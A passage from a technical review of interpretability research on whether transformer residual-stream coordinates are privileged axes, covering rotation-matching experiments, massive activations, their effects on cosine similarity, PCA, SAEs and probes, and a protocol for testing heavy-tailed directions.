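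6. Use gradient descent to find the rotation that gives the highest score.

A rotation preserves the distance between any two sentence representations, so a change in the score must come from the choice of axes. If the native axes are arbitrary, they should score the same as randomly rotated ones. They should score the same as the optimal rotation if each one already lines up with a target as well as any direction could.

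De Varda and colleagues first compared the coordinates of Pythia-160M with those of the 11 other models and of a second Pythia-160M trained from a different random start, using 627 sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with native axes and 0.25 with rotated ones. The difference of 0.021 (95% confidence interval 0.016 to 0.027) is small, but it was positive in all 12 comparisons. These correlations correspond to about 7% and 6% shared variance, so most of the agreement between models doesn't depend on the axes. The two Pythia models had the highest correlation, 0.30, but rotation lowered it by about as much as it did for the other pairs.

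The second set of targets came from brain scans of nine people reading the same sentences, in two experiments. Each target was the response of one voxel, a small volume of brain tissue, in a language-processing region. Rotation lowered the average correlation from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in the other, and all 12 models scored lower after rotation in both. The correlations are low partly because the measurements are noisy. Even in the most reliable voxels, responses to the same sentences in two sessions correlated at only about 0.09 on average in one experiment and 0.13 in the other.

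These comparisons show that some axes recur across systems, but not what they represent. To investigate this, de Varda and colleagues used linguistic properties as targets. The table gives the advantage of native over rotated axes, the number of models with this advantage, and the score after the optimal rotation.

| Target | Native minus rotated | Models with an advantage | Optimal score |
|---|---|---|---|
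| Correct or incorrect ending on an invented word | 0.038 | 11 of 12 | 0.678 |
| Grammatical or ungrammatical sentence (12 tasks) | 0.018 | 12 of 12 | 0.778 |
| Correct or incorrect category, as in "caterpillars, and other insects" or "gems" | 0.046 | 10 of 12 | 0.590 |
| How strongly people link a word to each of six senses | 0.054 | 11 of 12 | 0.598 |
| How pleasant, arousing or controllable a word's meaning is | 0.032 | 9 of 12 | 0.603 |

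Native axes also had the higher average score for all eight kinds of target (other models, two brain experiments and five linguistic properties) at all four depths tested. The difference was statistically significant in 28 of the 32 combinations of target and depth.

### Why the first tokens were left out

De Varda and colleagues excluded the first token of every sentence from the averages, and also the last token if it was punctuation or a special token. In most of the models, these tokens' vectors were orders of magnitude longer than the rest, and including them inflated the results.

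A massive activation might have this effect by making a coordinate's average depend on sentence length. Suppose one coordinate is 2,000 at the first token and small elsewhere. Its average is then about 200 in a ten-token sentence and 100 in a twenty-token one, so it mostly reflects sentence length. If two models each had such a coordinate, those two axes would match almost perfectly, even if the models had learned nothing in common about language. In a stream of 1,000 coordinates, a random rotation would spread the 2,000 over all of them, at around 63 each, which averages to about 6 in the shorter sentence and 3 in the longer one. Nearly all rotated axes would then reflect sentence length and match little else, which would widen the gap between native and rotated scores.

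Dropping the first token removes most massive activations, but not the outlier coordinates that are large on ordinary tokens. If such a coordinate also varies much more than the others, a random rotation mixes it into every axis, and the rotated axes become too similar to match a wide range of targets. De Varda and colleagues standardize each coordinate, which prevents this if done before the rotation. A more direct check would be to delete the known outlier coordinates and see whether the others still have an advantage over rotated axes.

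### The best rotation does much better

The optimal rotation beat the native axes for every model and target, usually by a wide margin. With a single target, the optimal rotation can point one axis in any direction, so its score is roughly that of an ordinary linear regression on all the coordinates. The gap between native and optimal scores therefore means that a mixture of coordinates carries much more information about a target such as grammaticality than any single coordinate does, as expected if most features do not lie along native axes.

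The gap was smaller for the brain data. When de Varda and colleagues included all the language voxels, randomly rotated axes scored 0.037 and 0.036 in the two experiments, native axes scored 0.044 and 0.047, and the best rotation scored 0.057 and 0.067. Native axes improved on random axes by about a third as much as the best rotation did.

De Varda and colleagues fitted a single rotation to all 16 linguistic tasks, and every score was within 0.015 of the score from a separate rotation. But the tasks contain only 23 quantities to predict, and even the narrowest of the 12 models has 768 coordinates. The result therefore doesn't suggest that a model could give every feature its own axis, which would be impossible under superposition.

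They call the native axes "partially canonical", meaning neither arbitrary nor the best available. The scores fit this description, but for linguistic features the axes are much closer to arbitrary than to the best available. For grammaticality, their advantage is only 0.018, compared with an optimal score of 0.778.

### Sparser readouts and slow growth in training

De Varda and colleagues also trained linear regressions to predict the linguistic properties from all the coordinates together, and computed the kurtosis of the regression weights, which is high when a few coordinates have most of the weight. Kurtosis was higher in the native axes than in rotated ones for every model, for the yes/no properties and for the ratings. They had first scaled all coordinates to the same variance, so outlier coordinates could not produce this result through their scale alone.

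They suggest that sparse readouts could help the network by reducing interference between features, though they did not test this. The regressions show how an outside observer can extract the information, but not whether the network's own layers also read it from a few coordinates. Testing that would require looking at the weights that read the stream.

To find out when the advantage arises, de Varda and colleagues followed Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, through 29 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, they compared two models of the same size with different random starts. Before training, native axes had an average advantage of 0.003, which was not significantly different from zero. After 143,000 steps, at the end of training, the average advantage was 0.014, ranging from 0.009 to 0.017 across model sizes.

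Most of the growth came after step 30,000, whereas the outliers that Conjecture tracked in Pythia developed much earlier. This difference in timing is some evidence that the advantage of native axes isn't just another effect of the outliers.

At all but the smallest size, native, rotated and optimal scores all peaked between about 500 and 2,000 steps, then fell and only partly recovered. The gap between native and rotated scores kept widening slowly even as the scores fell, so the advantage of native axes also didn't simply follow the models' overall similarity.

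### Adam could be the cause even if the axes have content

De Varda and colleagues mention Adam as a possible source of the advantage. They did not vary the optimizer, so the advantage could instead come from other parts of training that treat coordinates separately, such as the per-channel gains.

The symmetry argument does show that some such part must be involved. If a model is trained with SGD and has no per-channel gains, its native axes are a random choice, so on average they can't match other models, grammar or brain responses any better than rotated axes do. Even if the text determines which features a model learns, something else has to align those features with particular coordinates.

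Adam could, for instance, align part of a feature with a coordinate even if the model learned the feature from the text. One could test this by applying the matching procedure to the models that Kaul and colleagues trained with Adam, SGD and OrthoAdam. If Adam is the cause, the advantage should nearly disappear in models trained with SGD and a single gain.

De Varda and colleagues hypothesize that MLP neurons could explain why the axes of different models agree. Each residual coordinate receives a weighted sum of the neurons' outputs. If a few neurons supply most of that sum, the coordinate will respond to roughly the same inputs as they do. Adam might favour such concentration because it scales the update of each of these weights separately. If independently trained models also develop similar neurons, some of their residual coordinates would be similar too. One could test this by checking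 whether the best-matched coordinates receive their input from the best-matched neurons.

### What theory predicts

*Contravariance Theory* gives a theoretical reason for neurons to agree across models. It considers two networks whose activations are linear functions of each other's, both before and after a nonlinear layer. A ReLU neuron makes the layer's output change slope where the neuron's input crosses zero. A linear map can't create or remove such a change, so the second network must have a neuron that switches on at exactly the same inputs. That neuron's input is therefore a multiple of the first neuron's. If the task requires at least *m* neurons in a layer of width *d*, at least a fraction *m*/*d* of the neurons must match in this way.

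The residual stream has no equivalent of the change of slope, because the network only adds to the stream and reads it through matrices. The theory therefore predicts that two transformers' axes will match inside the MLP and attention layers but not in the stream, where the models need only be linearly related.

The small advantage that de Varda and colleagues measured is consistent with the theorem, which concerns only what a task forces on any network that solves it. Residual coordinates could still agree across models for another reason, such as the optimizer. But the theorem suggests that they should agree less than neurons do. Running the same matching procedure on the MLP neurons of the 12 models would test this.

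### Models that differ mostly by a rotation

McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, makes what looks like the opposite claim, that independently trained transformers compute the same function in randomly rotated versions of the same stream. The main evidence comes from nine 70-million-parameter Pythia models trained from different random starts. McCann ran each pair of models on the same text and found the orthogonal matrix *R* that best maps one model's activations to the other's.

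McCann then applied an SAE trained on one model to the activations of another. Without the rotation, its reconstructions in all but the earliest layers were worse than predicting the average activation. With the rotation, it explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

To find out whether *R* was itself random, McCann measured its distance from the identity matrix *I*, which leaves every axis in place. For *d* coordinates,

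‖*R* − *I*‖² = 2*d* − 2 × (sum of the diagonal entries of *R*)

A random rotation has a diagonal sum near zero, so with *d* = 512 the distance should be about √1,024, or 32. The measured average was 31.99. The eigenvalues of *R* were also distributed like those of a random rotation.

Neither check is much evidence about native axes, however. Reordering the coordinates or flipping their signs makes no difference to Adam, so even two models with exactly the same special axes would probably store them in a different order. A reordering that moves every axis also has a diagonal sum of zero and a distance of exactly 32. Its eigenvalues can also resemble those of a large random rotation, which are nearly uniform on the unit circle. For example, if the reordering moves all 512 axes in a single cycle, its eigenvalues are evenly spaced on that circle.

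The distance from *R* to the nearest reordering is a better check. It was 29.6, which corresponds to an average of 0.14 for the matched entries of *R*. A pure reordering would give 1, and chance alone would give roughly 0.13 or 0.14, because the search picks out large entries. The nine models are therefore far from being reordered copies of one another. But this check could easily miss an advantage as small as the one de Varda and colleagues found.

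The evidence that the models share the same features up to a rotation is also weaker than the reconstruction scores suggest. McCann ran the same experiment on a tiny transformer trained on matching brackets. The rotated activations had reconstruction scores of 0.98 to 0.99, but random noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 0.94 to 0.98. Good reconstruction may therefore require little more than matching means and covariances.

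A stricter test compares when individual SAE features are active in two models. In the Pythia models, the average correlation rose from nearly zero to between 0.25 and 0.44 after the rotation. So a rotation explains part of the difference between models but leaves much of it unexplained.

McCann found that SAEs trained separately on different Pythia models had dictionary directions that matched with an average cosine similarity above 0.9 in the middle layers, without any rotation to align them. This is hard to reconcile with randomly rotated streams, where the best match among about 4,000 directions should be around 0.16. McCann concludes that the dictionaries match but the weights that detect the features do not. The SAEs may instead have started from the same random directions and barely moved, since Korznikov and colleagues found that SAEs can score well with dictionaries that stay close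 to their starting values.

*Off-Axis, On Purpose* (Oskin, 2026) gives further evidence that a model can work equally well with different axes. Oskin compared two 125-million-parameter models with different random starts, after aligning them by the directions they use for output. In the earlier layers, the directions one model used to represent concepts were nearly perpendicular to the other's. Oskin also drew a set of axes at random before training and penalized correlation between those layers' activations along different axes. The model came to use the chosen axes and performed just as well on the tests.

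The rotation results and the matching results measure different things and don't conflict. McCann and Oskin compare whole sets of directions and find that most of the relation between two models doesn't depend on the native axes. De Varda and colleagues' scores between models are compatible with this, at 0.27 for native axes and 0.25 for rotated ones. Their matching procedure averages over hundreds of coordinates and many rotations, so it can also detect the small part of the relation that does depend on native axes. They find this part in Pythia models both larger and smaller than McCann and Oskin's. A slight preference for native axes can therefore exist in models whose streams are, for most purposes, rotated versions of one another.

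### Stronger axes in vision networks

Individual axes seem to matter more in image networks than in language models. In *Privileged representational axes in biological and artificial neural networks*, Khosla, Srivastava and colleagues (2025) found that axes agree between people's brains, between vision networks with different designs and training goals, and between networks and brains. De Varda and colleagues, who took their matching procedure from this work, report that native axes came much closer to the optimal rotation in that study than in language models. They suggest that language may require the same activations to represent more things at once.

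A simpler explanation is that many axes in convolutional networks are neurons, and the network applies a nonlinear function to each neuron separately. To test how much this matters, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, took a trained image classifier, rotated the inputs to one layer's nonlinear function, froze everything up to that point and retrained the rest. They then repeated this for each later layer in turn. Accuracy dropped substantially, about as far as if the frozen layers had never been trained. In a residual stream, by contrast, the next matrix can undo a rotation.

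The evidence is less clear on whether different image networks learn the same axes. *Soft Matching Distance* (2023) reports that the axes of convolutional networks agree more than chance would predict across random initializations, architectures and datasets. Brown and colleagues found that the best one-to-one matching of neurons between two trained networks gave a correlation well below 1, and that making the networks up to 32 times wider hardly improved the correlation. Two untrained networks matched better than two trained ones at all but the narrowest widths.

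These findings differ largely because the studies made different comparisons. *Soft Matching Distance* tested whether networks' native axes match better than rotated axes of the same networks. Brown and colleagues tested whether two networks are the same up to a reordering of neurons, and whether training brings them closer to that. The native axes of trained networks can match better than rotated ones even if the networks are not reorderings of each other and training does not bring them closer to being so.

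Brown and colleagues also found that when two networks shared two frozen early blocks, the axes of their later layers matched much better, including in a vision transformer. Residual connections carry the coordinates of early blocks forward, so later layers may partly reuse them. If so, arbitrary axes in the early blocks could carry over to later layers.

Training may explain the agreement here too. Robinson (2025) reports that whether networks develop specialized neurons resembling those in the brain depends on properties of their training, not strictly on their architecture.

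### Rotating the outliers away

QuaRot, a method for running models in 4-bit arithmetic, makes practical use of the freedom to rotate. It rotates a trained model's residual stream so that no coordinate is much larger than the others.

The earlier example of 1,000 standard normal entries with one set to 20 shows why this helps. A simple 4-bit scheme divides the entries by a scale factor that maps the largest to 7, then rounds them to whole numbers from −7 to 7. With a largest entry of 20, the levels are about 2.9 apart in the original units, and roughly 85% of the ordinary entries round to zero. After a random rotation, the largest entry is around 4, the levels are about 0.6 apart, and only about a fifth of the entries round to zero.

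The rotated model makes the same predictions in exact arithmetic, so a trained model can work without heavy tails on its coordinates. The outlier direction keeps its strength of 20 but now runs diagonally across all the axes.

By the same reasoning, the advantage of native axes makes no difference to a trained model's predictions in exact arithmetic. If de Varda and colleagues had first rotated Pythia-160M at random, it would have scored about 0.25 instead of 0.27 against other models, but its predictions would have been the same. Their optimal rotation would give a model 23 axes that track linguistic properties well, also without changing its behaviour. The scores measure how easily someone can read the information one coordinate at a time, and they can provide clues about how the model was trained.

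### Privilege relative to the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, proposes a definition of privileged directions that doesn't depend on coordinates. It starts with the output matrix row for the token the model is about to predict. This direction changes with each prediction, and it rotates with the model. After removing it, Guda ranks the remaining directions by how much they vary between prompts. In 18 models, the leading directions had a more intricate local structure than the later ones, and this difference was greater than in an ordinary ranking by variance. Guda also reports that the predicted token's direction is 84 to 87 degrees from the main directions of variation. Such large angles are not very remarkable, because in thousands of dimensions almost any two random directions are within a degree or two of perpendicular.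 The main weakness, which Guda acknowledges, is that the analysis wasn't repeated with other tokens' directions removed instead. The ordinary ranking removes no direction, so comparing against it can't show whether the predicted token is special. If removing other tokens' directions gave the same pattern, the pattern would have nothing to do with the prediction.

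## What follows for interpretability methods that depend on the axes

Rotating a model's residual stream leaves its predictions unchanged in exact arithmetic, but it can change the results of some interpretability methods. Those results depend partly on the choice of axes, so a researcher who relies on them needs evidence that the axes are special. Methods whose results stay the same under rotation avoid this problem, but a very strong direction can still obscure all the others. The table sorts the common methods into these two groups.

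| Method | Effect of rotating the activations | How heavy tails can mislead it |
|---|---|---|
| Reading or zeroing one residual coordinate | Changes the result | The coordinate may matter only because it holds a massive activation |
| Cosine similarity, PCA, steering vectors | None, apart from rotating the directions found | One strong direction can outweigh all the others |
| Linear probes, SAEs, ICA | Little or none, depending on penalty and optimizer | Extreme tokens can dominate the fit |
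| Reading or zeroing one MLP neuron | Changes what the network computes | The neuron may be extreme only because it writes a massive activation |

### Reading or zeroing one coordinate

De Varda and colleagues point out that studying single coordinates would make no sense if the axes were arbitrary, because a random direction would work just as well. They found that native axes have only a small advantage on average, so a claim about any one coordinate still needs its own comparison with rotated axes.

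Zeroing a coordinate shows whether the model depends on it, but not why. *Embracing Anisotropy* (Roh, Cho and Kim, 2026) zeroed each coordinate in turn, in every layer, and tested the models on 57 subjects from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. Zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each subject lowered Qwen-3-8B's average accuracy from 73% to 22%, about the score expected from guessing. Zeroing the hundredth most damaging coordinate lowered it by only 1.3 points. A model reduced to guessing has probably lost something more general than knowledge of one subject, and an obvious candidate is a massive activation that the attention heads need.

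A massive activation and a topic signal can share an axis, as they do in coordinate 334 of Gemma-2-2B-IT. On a question about cellular respiration, the coordinate's value (averaged over layers) was 2,048 at the beginning-of-text marker, 147 at "biology" and 138 at "Krebs". On mathematics questions, mathematical terms made up just over half of its 100 strongest tokens. Zeroing the coordinate everywhere removes both signals, so the resulting damage can't be attributed to either one. A better experiment would zero it only at the marker, and then only at the other tokens.

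On biology questions, biological terms made up 73% of the strongest tokens for another coordinate, 2106. This is little evidence that the coordinate detects biology until we know the percentage for a random direction on the same text, because biology questions are full of biological terms.

### How one coordinate can decide a cosine similarity

Researchers usually measure the similarity of two activation vectors by the cosine of the angle between them:

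cos(*u*, *v*) = Σ *uᵢvᵢ* / (‖*u*‖ ‖*v*‖)

Each coordinate contributes the product of its two values to the dot product of two activation vectors, so a coordinate 100 times larger than the rest in both vectors counts 10,000 times as much. Suppose each vector has 999 standard normal entries and one outlier coordinate. Two tokens are related if their ordinary entries have a correlation of 0.8, and unrelated if the correlation is zero.

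| Pair of tokens | Outlier values | Cosine | Cosine without the outlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated | 100 and 100 | 0.91 | 0 |
| Related | 100 and 100 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Related | 100 and 20 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

A constant outlier makes all tokens look alike, but related pairs still score higher than unrelated ones. If the outlier varies across tokens, unrelated pairs can score higher, as in the last row.

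Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, found both effects in early language models. In the last layer of GPT-2, three of the 768 coordinates accounted for 97% of the average cosine similarity between random tokens. When they removed one coordinate from layer 11 of BERT and recomputed the similarities, the new values explained only 5% of the variance in the old ones. That coordinate had therefore largely determined which tokens had similar representations.

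They also zeroed single coordinates in the last layers and found that those that dominated cosine similarity had little effect on GPT-2's predictions. This is compatible with the large drops measured by Roh and colleagues, who zeroed coordinates in every layer, because the attention heads have already used any massive activation by the last layer.

Newer models have the same problem unless they were trained to compare texts. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (Parupudi, 2026) compared 19 similarity measures on 19 text encoders with up to 7 billion parameters. In nine of the encoders, including Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, a single coordinate held more than 1% of the total variance. For these nine, the best alternative to cosine improved rank correlation with the correct answers by 0.055 on average. For the other ten, mostly models fine-tuned to compare texts, the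 gain was 0.001. Scaling every vector to length one changed almost nothing, so the problem comes from a shared direction rather than from differences in length.

Parupudi then removed the ten directions with the most variance. In the nine affected encoders, this raised the average score of cosine similarity from 0.32 to 0.42, while removing ten random directions barely changed the advantage of the other measures. In the ten unaffected encoders, removing the top directions slightly lowered the score, presumably because those directions carried useful information.

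Some of the popular remedies depend on the axes, although cosine similarity does not. Rank correlation replaces each entry with its rank within the vector, so the outlier counts only as the largest of 1,000 entries, and the unrelated pair in the first row above gets a value close to 0. But if we first apply the same random rotation to both vectors, the outlier is spread across all the coordinates. This adds the same pattern, with entries of about 3, to both vectors, and the rank correlation rises to about 0.90. Standardizing each coordinate, which Timkey and van Schijndel found most effective, also works best when the strong direction lies along an axis. Removing the top principal components works in any rotation.

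### Principal components and steering vectors

Because PCA picks directions by variance, a few extreme tokens can determine the first principal component. If 999 coordinates are standard normal and another is 2,000 on the first of every 1,000 tokens but unremarkable on the rest, that coordinate has a variance of about 4,000, which is 80% of the total.

Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that the first principal component (PC1) accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the activation variance in the middle layers of ten models. In Pythia-160M, its share was above 92% in the middle layers but never more than about 5% in versions with untrained weights, so training creates the dominant direction.

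Dropping the first token, a common precaution, isn't always enough. The table gives PC1's share of the variance after Delisle and Tan refitted it without certain tokens.

| Model | All tokens | Without the first position | Also without special tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 97% | 4% | 4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% | 3% | 3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, no beginning-of-text marker | 98% | 91% | 91% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 77% | 67% | 15% |
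| Pythia-1.4B | 96% | 92% | 92% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |

In Gemma, padding probably pushed the marker out of the first position in many texts. In Pythia and Qwen, the dominant direction must also be strong at later tokens.

Steering vectors can pick up the same extreme values. A researcher typically averages the activations over each of two contrasting sets of prompts, subtracts one average from the other, and adds the difference to the residual stream to change the model's behaviour. A massive activation at the first token makes each average depend on prompt length, so if the prompts in one set are longer, part of the steering vector reflects only that difference in length.

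Roh and colleagues found that steering models along only the coordinates with the largest average values gave better accuracy than steering with the whole vector in 34 of 57 MMLU subjects. A result at least this favorable would occur by chance about 9% of the time, so it is weak evidence that these coordinates work better for steering. Leaving the first token out of the averages would make the comparison cleaner.

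### What a dominant direction does to sparse autoencoders

An SAE learns by reducing its squared reconstruction error, and a direction that holds 97% of the variance also holds 97% of the error to be removed. Delisle and Tan split the unexplained share of the variance into two parts. If PC1 holds a share *w* of the variance, then

total error = *w* × (error along PC1) + (1 − *w*) × (error elsewhere)

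SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the fraction of variance they leave unexplained outside PC1 is close to the total unexplained fraction divided by 1 − *w*, where *w* is PC1's share of the total variance. With *w* at 97%, an SAE that leaves 0.4% of the total variance unexplained leaves about 13% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. In Qwen-2.5-7B, SAEs explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside PC1.

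The dominant direction also distorts rankings of SAE features. Delisle and Tan ranked features by how much the model's prediction loss rose when they set each one to zero. They looked for each feature in SAEs trained from other random starts, counting a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7. In GPT-2, about 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

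If *v* is the dominant direction and *u* is perpendicular to it, an SAE can represent 100 units of *v* with one feature along *v*, or with two features, 0.5*v* + 0.87*u* and 0.5*v* − 0.87*u*, each with strength 100, because the *u* parts cancel. Almost any *u* works, so different training runs learn different pairs. Deleting one of the two features removes half of *v* from the reconstruction and adds 87 units along *u*, which has nothing to do with the input. The deleted feature then looks very important. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature outside PC1 reproduced 88 to 100% of the damage caused by deleting the whole feature.

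In TopK SAEs, which limit only the number of active features, both representations are equally good. A penalty on total strength favours the single feature, which has a total strength of 100 instead of 200. When Delisle and Tan added such a penalty in GPT-2, the share of top-50 features with a match rose from 6% to 95%, while reconstruction error stayed almost the same.

In the models with unstable top features, removing PC1 from the activations before training and adding it back to the SAE's output raised the share of top features with a match to between 73% and 99.5%. For an existing SAE, leaving features that point partly along PC1 out of the ranking is enough. In Pythia-1.4B, editing features from the corrected ranking switched a sentence's verb between "is" and "are" 32% of the time, while editing features from the original ranking never did. However, only about half of all features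 had a match whether or not PC1 was removed, so massive activations explain the instability of the top-ranked features but not of SAEs in general.

#### How current training handles extreme tokens

SAE developers deal with long activation vectors in several ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024) leaves out beginning, end and padding tokens and divides all other vectors by one fixed number. This division makes layers comparable, but a vector 50 times longer than the rest remains 50 times longer. The same is true in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), which divides by the average length. *ScopeSAE* (2026) rescales each token's vector separately, which limits the influence of long vectors. It also subtracts the average of each vector's coordinates, so the result depends slightly on the axes.

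These choices can greatly change the apparent quality of an SAE. For several public SAEs, Delisle and Tan divided the error outside PC1 by the total error. A ratio near 1 means the usual score is fair. The median ratio was at most 1.05 for Gemma Scope, but the ratio reached 1.56 in a middle layer of the 9-billion-parameter Gemma model. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2, which rescale each token, had a ratio of 1.03 on rescaled activations and 10.9 on the original ones. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) removed extremely long vectors before training. Its SAEs had a median ratio of about 99 when Delisle and Tan included these vectors, and about 1.03 in the early and middle layers when they excluded the longest 0.8% of vectors.

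An analyst who puts an SAE's output back into the model should pass the tokens with long vectors through unchanged. In GPT-2, an SAE trained without these vectors explained the ordinary tokens about as well as before, but its squared error on all tokens together was 3.5 times the total variance. Even a small relative error at the first position can harm predictions. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) found that first tokens were the easiest to reconstruct relative to their size, yet replacing them with the reconstruction hurt predictions the most.

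#### Do learned directions line up with outlier coordinates?

Delisle and Tan come closest to an answer, although they compared features with PC1, not with the coordinates themselves. Each SAE had 38 to 106 features that pointed partly along PC1, about 1% of the total. Five of the ten SAEs also had one or two features that pointed mostly along it, and these reappeared in every training run. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) had already found frequently active features that line up with the constant an SAE adds to every reconstruction. According to Delisle and Tan, that paper also identified pairs of features that point in opposite directions along PC1. Massive activations occupy only a few coordinates, so these features probably lie close to outlier coordinates, but no one seems to have measured this directly.

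This would be easy to measure, because a random unit vector in 768 dimensions has on average 0.13% of its squared length in any given coordinate, so a share of 20% in a known outlier coordinate would stand out. For ICA, the direction to compare with outlier coordinates is the one that writes a component back, which Liu and Han distinguish from the one that reads the component's value from an activation. Whitening shrinks directions with high variance, so a component that lies along an outlier coordinate may have a large entry there in its writing direction but a tiny one in its reading direction.

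### Probes

A probe is a simple model, usually linear, that predicts a property of the text from the activations. If it is trained with a penalty that depends only on the length of the weight vector, rotating the activations before training does not change its predictions. A penalty on the absolute values of the weights favours solutions that use few coordinates, so the trained probe depends on the axes.

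Both penalties favour strong directions. A weight of 0.01 on a direction with standard deviation 100 affects the prediction as much as a weight of 1 on a direction with standard deviation 1, but its squared penalty is 10,000 times smaller. Whitening the activations removes this bias, though it can amplify noise in weak directions.

Extreme values can also hide information from a linear probe. In Pythia-1.4B, the size of a token's PC1 value had a rank correlation of about 0.54 with how often the token occurs in text. Yet a linear probe on PC1 alone explained only 0.2% of the variation in log frequency, probably because a few huge values dominated the fit. Probes on the whole activation vector explained more than 90% in all eight models that Delisle and Tan tested, and they still did when PC1 was removed. A probe on many directions can therefore work well despite massive activations, but a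 poor result on a single heavy-tailed direction doesn't prove that the direction carries no information.

### MLP neurons are a separate case

Studying MLP neurons individually is better justified because the network applies a nonlinear function to each one separately. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested how few neurons can account for a behaviour. They gave Llama 3.1 8B sentence openings, such as "The secretaries near the cars", and compared its scores for the right and wrong verb forms, here "have" and "has".

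1. Let *m* be the score of the right verb minus the score of the wrong one.
2. On 300 pairs of sentences that differ in whether the subject is singular or plural, use gradients to estimate how much each unit contributes to *m*.
3. Keep the *k* units with the largest contributions, which form the circuit, and set all the others to their average activation.
4. On 40 new pairs, compute the circuit's faithfulness, (*m* with the circuit − *m* with no units kept) / (*m* of the full model − *m* with no units kept).

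A faithfulness of 1 means the circuit alone reproduces the model's preference. Arora and colleagues also checked that setting only the circuit to its average removes the preference.

A circuit of about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect results on both tests, which makes it as small as the circuits found with SAE features. This result depends partly on the method used to estimate contributions. With Integrated Gradients, an older method that averages gradients over several steps between two inputs, neuron circuits still had to be somewhat larger than SAE circuits. The difference disappeared with RelP, which holds attention weights and normalization factors fixed while computing a single gradient.

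They also traced how the model answers a question about the capital of the state containing Dallas. Of 257 neurons with large contributions, they chose 23 with informative descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group did not alter the top answer. Across 50 such questions, changing one neuron switched most answers from the capital to the state.

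#### Why a small circuit need not have clean parts

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. Neurons in a small circuit can be polysemantic too, because a neuron can have one clear role in sentences about secretaries and cars and other roles in text that the experiment never used. The Dallas circuit shows signs of this. Its "Dallas" group includes a neuron described as responding mainly to Houston, and its "say Austin" group includes one for words ending in "un". These neurons help with the task, but their descriptions don't match their roles in it.

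SAE features are also an imperfect standard, because an SAE leaves part of the activation unexplained and a circuit built from its features may need that part. Neurons account for the whole activation, but Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

Heavy tails also occur in neurons. *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models* (2025) found extreme values in neurons of a few early and late layers, in fixed positions and mostly at starting tokens and tokens with little meaning. A neuron with very high kurtosis across tokens may therefore help write or cancel a massive activation.

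#### Why the result does not carry over to residual coordinates

The same experiments directly compare the two kinds of axes. An MLP's output to the residual stream is its neurons' activations multiplied by a matrix, so the activations and the output describe the same contribution to the stream. But Arora and colleagues needed circuits about 100 times larger when they used the output's coordinates as units instead of the neurons. They suggest that the nonlinear function makes the neuron axes special, while nothing comparable happens to the output's coordinates.

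There is therefore reason for training to favor particular neurons, but no reason for it to favor particular residual coordinates apart from influences such as Adam and the per-channel gains. Finding clean neurons supports further work on neurons but does not justify reading residual coordinates one at a time.

### A protocol for a striking direction

An analyst who finds a residual-stream direction with a very heavy tail can test whether it represents something using the following checks, listed from least to most effort.

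1. Compute both kurtoses: kurtosis across tokens along the direction, and kurtosis across coordinates for the tokens where the direction is strongest. If both are high, the direction may lie along a native axis. If only kurtosis across tokens is high, the direction is probably spread over many coordinates. If only kurtosis across coordinates is high, the likely cause is an outlier coordinate that is steady on all tokens.
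2. Compare with random rotations. Rotating the activations and the direction together should bring kurtosis across coordinates down to about 3 and leave kurtosis across tokens unchanged. If the latter changes, there is a mistake in the code. Then measure kurtosis across tokens for random directions in whitened data. If they have similar tails, the direction isn't special. For a direction found by a search, run the same search on Gaussian noise with the same number of samples.
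3. Drop the sink tokens. These include starting tokens and, as Su and colleagues note, delimiters and words with little meaning. One practical rule is to drop every token whose vector is more than ten times the median length, measured in a middle layer because the longest vectors shrink near the output. If the tail disappears, the direction mainly marks sinks.
4. Normalize the remaining rows to length one. If the tail disappears now, a few long vectors or a mixture of lengths caused it. If most of it remains, the direction itself is selective.
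5. Refit on documents that played no part in the search, and match the new directions to the old one by their values on the same text. If the direction returns, it is probably not an accident of the sample. If it doesn't, it may be noise, or the method may have several equally good ways to describe the same structure, as with the SAE features that share PC1. According to Delisle and Tan, *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that individual SAE features often fail to recur while the subspaces they span largely do. An analyst should therefore also check whether a combination of the new directions reproduces the old one.
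6. Intervene on the direction in the running model.

The table applies the first five checks to three made-up directions in a stream with 1,000 coordinates, standard normal noise and a million tokens. The first is a native axis with a value of 2,000 at the first of every 1,000 tokens. The second is a random direction carrying a feature of strength 20 on 1% of tokens. The third is a random direction along which a single freak token lies 100 standard deviations out.

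| Kurtosis | First-token marker | Feature | Freak token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Across tokens | 1,000 | 63 | 101 |
| Across coordinates, at the strongest tokens | 1,000 | 3 | 3 |
| The same, after a random rotation | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Across tokens, without sink tokens | 3 | 63 | 101 |
| The same, with normalized rows | 3 | 55 | 4 |
| The same, on new documents | 3 | 55 | 3 |

The order of the checks matters because the first-token marker would still have a kurtosis of about 250 if the analyst normalized the rows but kept the sink tokens.

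A direction that passes these five checks is a good candidate for a feature, but a word detector in an untrained network could also pass them. An intervention can show whether the trained model uses the direction, if the analyst chooses the replacement value carefully. Delisle and Tan replaced PC1's value in several ways and measured the prediction loss.

| Model | Unchanged | Average over all tokens | Average for the same position | Random direction replaced instead |
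|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 | 3.94 |
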